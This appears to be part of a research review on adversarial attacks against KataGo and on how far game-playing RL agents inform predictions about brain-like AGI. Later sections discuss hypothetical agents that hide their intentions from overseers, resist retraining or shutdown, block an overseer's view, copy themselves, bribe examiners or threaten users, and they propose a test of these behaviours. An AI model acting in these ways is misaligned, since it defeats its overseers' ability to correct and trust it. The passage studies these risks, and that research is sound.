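If missing experience is the cause, adding it to training should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search passes per move.

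*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that handles distant parts of the board differently from KataGo's. The team trained new attackers against each defended program, which used 65,536 search passes per move.

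| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these attackers used rings. People see only slight differences between the rings and find the new ones no harder to defend against, but KataGo's defences didn't carry over from one to the next. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, notes that each new version of KataGo in the nine rounds could resist every earlier attacker but not unseen ones.

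Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 passes. KataGo had the correct rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids, but it still misjudged the rule's consequences.

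KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network learns a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large groups. The transformer also lost, which counts against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never explore certain kinds of position. Self-play in Go apparently produced too few rings for the program to learn to distinguish groups that are safe from groups that only look safe, whereas self-play in chess did produce games in which the side with more material failed to win.

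The nine rounds, like the minimax-regret method from the maze experiments, depend on an adversary that can find the revealing cases. In Go, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy.

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the weakness as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The commenter asks whether KataGo has almost the right concept of a safe group, with one or two bugs, or has a vast number of such gaps. Attacks using rings of stones have succeeded repeatedly, which suggests one badly learned concept more than many unrelated ones, although the two-stone attack is an exception. The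 defences made some attacks harder. One new attacker beat the KataGo version from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 search passes, but in 4% at 4,096.

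## How far the tested agents resemble a brain-like AGI

The agents in these experiments play games and move simulated robots, while Byrnes's predictions concern a system that could run a company or invent new technology. The results apply to that system only if it shares whatever caused them in the agents.

### Why MuZero and not a language model

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) says that the safety profile of a brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero's than with a language model's, although it would not be exactly like either. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives one reason. A language model gets most of its abilities from learning to continue human text, so it copies what it sees people write. An agent like MuZero that watches someone queue for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue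 if it already wants ice cream. Byrnes therefore treats kindness as some evidence of good character in a language model, but not in a reinforcement learning agent. By this standard, Dreamer 4 resembles a brain-like AGI less than DreamerV3 does, because its policy began as an imitation of human players.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also expect powerful agents to learn mainly from their own experience. David Silver helped create AlphaZero and MuZero, and Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning and Dyna. They describe agents that learn over many years, pursue long-term goals, and plan with a world model that predicts events and rewards. Both have since started companies along these lines. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence trains agents without human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia Capital's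 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's Oak Lab as an attempt to build agents that never stop learning. The shift to such agents is still a forecast, and by Byrnes's own estimate, more than 90% of AI researchers were working on language models in 2025.

Richard Ngo and colleagues argue more narrowly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that if an agent's reward model is biased, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse. For example, the robot that has learned to value a cube next to the mug drops the cube halfway when its predictions are poor, but delivers it to the mug every time when they are good.

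Many of the earlier failures, in MuZero and in the Pong experiments, came from poor prediction. An AGI would have to predict far better than these systems, so such failures should become rarer, and wrong values should account for more of the failures that remain.

### Whether the critic chooses or only teaches

Byrnes's AGI consults its critic when it decides what to do. Several of the tested agents don't.

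| Agent | What picks the action | Critic's part at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agents in CoinRun and the mazes | Actor | None |
| DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 | Actor | None |
| MuZero | Tree search with a learned model | Rates the end of each branch |
| AlphaZero and KataGo | Tree search with the true rules | Rates the end of each branch |
| Brain-like AGI | Comparison of plans | Decides whether to keep a plan |

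One consequence concerns repairs. A corrected critic would affect MuZero's very next search, but DreamerV3's behaviour only after further training.

Another difference is how much the critic's errors affect the agent's choices. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans that are all worth 0.5, and its critic's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-rated plan will have a rating of about 0.82, compared with about 0.65 if the agent considers only 10 plans. A planner that picks the highest-rated plan therefore favors plans its critic overestimates, and it does so each time it acts. DreamerV3's actor learns from many imagined rollouts, so random errors partly average out, though consistent ones don't. A faulty critic would therefore probably do more harm in Byrnes's design than it does in agents without planning.

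The distinction also makes the CoinRun critic's value estimates, which did not depend on the coin, more relevant to Byrnes's predictions than the actor's run to the end of the level.

MuZero is a partial match, since it kept about 90% of its performance without deep search at test time. The version of Dream-MPC built on Dreamer may come closest, because it combines a Dreamer-type world model with planning when it acts. Its creators checked it for model exploitation on only one task, and it did badly on that task.

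Some alignment researchers think that human preferences are a critic's estimates. If so, an engineer might be able to read or edit an AGI's goals in one place. A common objection is that most people don't want heroin, even though it would strongly activate their reward system, so this preference must be stored in the actor. Defenders reply that a person who thinks ahead imagines addiction and its consequences, and the critic assigns that future a low value.

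The objection also seems to confuse the critic with the reward function. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* points out that in most model-based designs, a part of the reward function that has never fired has no influence on what the agent explicitly wants now. For example, if someone has never taken heroin, their critic has never learned from that reward. Byrnes uses addictive drugs as an example of goal misgeneralization in humans, in which the reward function would rate the drug highly, but the value function rates it poorly and the person acts on the value function. Some people go further and take naltrexone to block the reward from opioids, which the designer of the reward function would see as an agent tampering with its own training.

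The objection is stronger for habits. A person acting out of habit may not consult the critic until after the action, if at all. An AGI that turned its frequent plans into habits would have the same divided control as MuZero, and its old habits would persist for a while after its critic was corrected.

### Whether agents come to want reward

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, but doesn't automatically become something the trained agent wants. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot later works out what the button does and could seize it. But past rewards strengthened its thoughts about trash, not about the button. It may also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor, which it would now consider bad.

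CoinRun fits this account well, since rewards for touching a coin produced an agent that ran to a wall. Byrnes would agree that a value function can differ from the reward function that trained it. But he expects continued value learning to bring the agent's values closer to the reward function, including its loopholes, while Turner expects reward to remain a minor motive at most.

Turner later limited the essay's argument to model-free methods such as PPO, but still expected similar conclusions for many model-based agents. A planner that searched directly for the highest true reward would be an exception. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, comes close because it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. AlphaZero's search relies on a learned estimate of who will win, so Turner does not count it as optimizing reward.

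Critics reply that even model-free training can produce an agent that pursues reward. In a simple thought experiment, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so after the reward moves to the right. A second network has a memory of its recent rewards and is trained by the same method while the reward moves back and forth. It learns to switch levers after a few failures, and still does so when its parameters are frozen. The second network behaves as though it pursues reward, because its training contained cases that separated reward from the left lever. The CoinRun agents likewise changed their behaviour when training separated the coin from the wall.

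de Font Reaulx proposed a third account in a 2026 talk. Reward normally both teaches the agent and serves as its target, but here it is only evidence about a hidden quantity, and the agent aims at that quantity. Someone who wants a donut and then reads that it contains 600 calories wants it less, although no new reward has arrived. The game experiments do not test this, since their environments gave the agents no separate information about what was worth wanting.

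### What game worlds leave out

A CoinRun level contains only a few things that accompany reward. An AGI's world model would contain vastly more, which could make the intended value easier or harder to learn. The CoinRun agent may have failed because it had no usable concept of a coin, whereas an AGI that understood human language would surely have a concept of honesty. But the AGI would also have many more proxies that could be credited for the reward. The prediction about ontological crises remains untested, because no game agent has had to decide what to value after discovering that its idea of a coin was confused. Games also don't show how an agent would extend a fuzzy concept such as human flourishing.

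The tested agents have no knowledge of themselves, because nothing in Atari or Go rewards an agent for representing its own code, its training or the people who run it. Ngo and colleagues call the ability to use such knowledge "situational awareness". Language models have had some situational awareness for years. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its architecture and training.

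An agent that doesn't know how it is trained and tested can't plan to tamper with its reward or behave well only during tests, so its failure to do so isn't evidence that it is safe. Game results probably make agents look safer than they would be with such knowledge. But the knowledge could make an agent that already had good values safer, since it might protect those values, as people do when they avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes's prediction that agents will manipulate themselves or their training remains untested.

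In almost all these experiments, the task reward depended on what happened in the environment. Byrnes thinks the human brain rewards people partly according to what they are thinking, using something like a probe of the planning system. He thinks this helps explain why most people care about others. Nobody knows how to write such a reward function. If someone did, the game results might exaggerate the danger of an AGI that used it. They are a better guide to an AGI whose rewards depend only on what happens in its environment.

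Even then they leave out the case that worries Byrnes most, in which an agent learns "don't get caught lying" instead of "don't lie". A game's code registers every coin, so the agent can't hide anything from it. Researchers could change this by penalizing an agent for stepping on certain tiles only when a camera is pointing at them. The critic's ratings of those tiles with the camera turned away would show which rule the agent had learned. To test generalization, the researchers would need to leave unwatched tiles out of training, because an agent that had stepped on them without a penalty would have learned the reward function correctly.

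**Little learning after deployment.** In the main tests in CoinRun, the mazes and Go, the agents had stopped learning. Ngo and colleagues likewise assume separate training and deployment phases for simplicity, while Silver and Sutton expect learning to continue throughout an agent's life. A proxy lasts longer in these tests than it would in an agent that kept learning, because later rewards can't correct it, but the agent also has less time to find and learn loopholes. The tests therefore don't check Byrnes's prediction that more value learning makes lasting proxies less of a problem and loopholes more of one. He adds that learning from a plan's result comes too late if the plan was to copy the agent elsewhere or edit its reward function.

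DreamerV3 gives so little weight to rewards even a minute away that it has little reason to make long investments. Byrnes imagines a capable agent with the goal of helping a user learn Spanish over five years. It might copy itself and amass money around the world to pay for tutors and research, or bribe whoever runs the final exam. Game tests probably understate this kind of danger. Byrnes's strongest prediction about new plans, that a critic will wrongly approve of inventions unlike anything in its past, is also untested. A designer could limit the agent to goals for the next hour, but it could then no longer make long-term plans, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want from these agents.

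### Adjustable rewards and fixed costs

Silver and Sutton think people can often correct a bad reward function by trial and error. They suggest a neural network that combines measurable signals according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Feedback from the user would then adjust the combination. If an agent told to make paperclips began to worry people, the reward would change before the agent consumed the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

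Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture of reward signals does not help if every mixture is dangerous. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and it could get better feedback by threatening the user. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on people noticing harm while they can still reverse it, and Byrnes's reply assumes that the agent could prevent this. Atari experiments test neither assumption, because a designer can always restart the game.

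In Yann LeCun's design, a fixed "intrinsic cost" module scores discomfort, such as low battery power, and the agent tries to keep this cost low over time. A critic learns to predict the cost. LeCun wants the module fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Unlike the reward function in Byrnes's account, the module can score predicted situations as well as the present one. Errors by the critic would therefore matter mainly for outcomes beyond the part of a plan that the agent simulates in detail.

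In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that nobody has written the fixed rule. LeCun suggests that it could include pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain, but a program can't measure these directly. Byrnes supposes that people would score video frames for things like joy and praise, and that engineers would train a network on the scores and then freeze it. Generalization can then fail in two places. The frozen network may give wrong scores to scenes unlike those that people scored, and the critic may mispredict the network's score for a new plan. An agent that searches for plans that score well will tend to find both kinds of error. For instance, it might edit films of happy people until odd textures produced an extremely favourable score.

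The earlier experiments give some support to both worries. The simulated arm that learned to spin was exploiting a flaw in its learned reward, and an opponent found a flaw in KataGo's learned value function, its blindness to rings. Freezing the network would stop its standards from drifting but would also preserve any mistakes. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the problems.

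### Retraining until the agent behaves

Byrnes argues that today's successes are weak evidence of safety because of the "usual agent debugging loop", in which developers retrain an agent until it behaves. Suppose an attempt at a reward function fails 90% of the time under one theory and 30% of the time under another. If a team publishes its first attempt whatever happens, the probability of a well-behaved agent is 10% under the first theory and 70% under the second, so a well-behaved agent favours the second theory by seven to one. If the team can make up to 20 independent attempts and stops when one works, the probabilities rise to about 88% and almost 100%, and a well-behaved agent favours the second theory by only 1.14 to one.

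The argument so far is about selection, and it would apply even if retraining always worked. Byrnes also claims that retraining will eventually stop working. A good planner prepares for obstacles. If an agent wants something its programmers don't, and expects them to shut it down or retrain it, then they are an obstacle, and it may hide its intentions until they can no longer interfere. Byrnes expects developers to get impressive and profitable results up to that point, followed by a rather sharp change.

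Warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt at deception, might come first, but he expects developers to train those away and conclude that they have solved the problem. Ngo and colleagues similarly write that after penalizing misbehaviour, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether the agent has improved or is misbehaving more subtly.

Byrnes does not apply this claim to every current system. In a 2025 comment, he expected the loop to keep working on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, whose dishonesty he thought developers could correct without new ideas, so success there would not count against his claim. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), an imagined optimist objects that Byrnes has no evidence about future superintelligent systems. Byrnes answers that there is "no evidence either way", at least of that type.

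Researchers can test parts of this claim in a small world, without waiting for a catastrophe. They could train a model-based agent to value the end of a level, then add an overseer who retrains any agent seen running past a coin. They could let the agent block the overseer's view for a small penalty, and gradually improve its planning. The test is fair only if the agent's imagined rollouts show that being seen leads to retraining, and that retraining leads to an outcome its current critic rates as worse. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to resist retraining.

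Byrnes's claim implies that such agents should block the view more often as their planning improves. It would count against the claim if agents that could foresee retraining and easily prevent it still allowed it, however well they planned. Researchers could also penalize blocking whenever they detect it, then test the agent in places where they had never been able to detect it. If the agent stopped blocking there too and no longer ran past the coin, that would also count against the claim, because the debugging loop would have corrected the agent's values and not just the visible warning sign.
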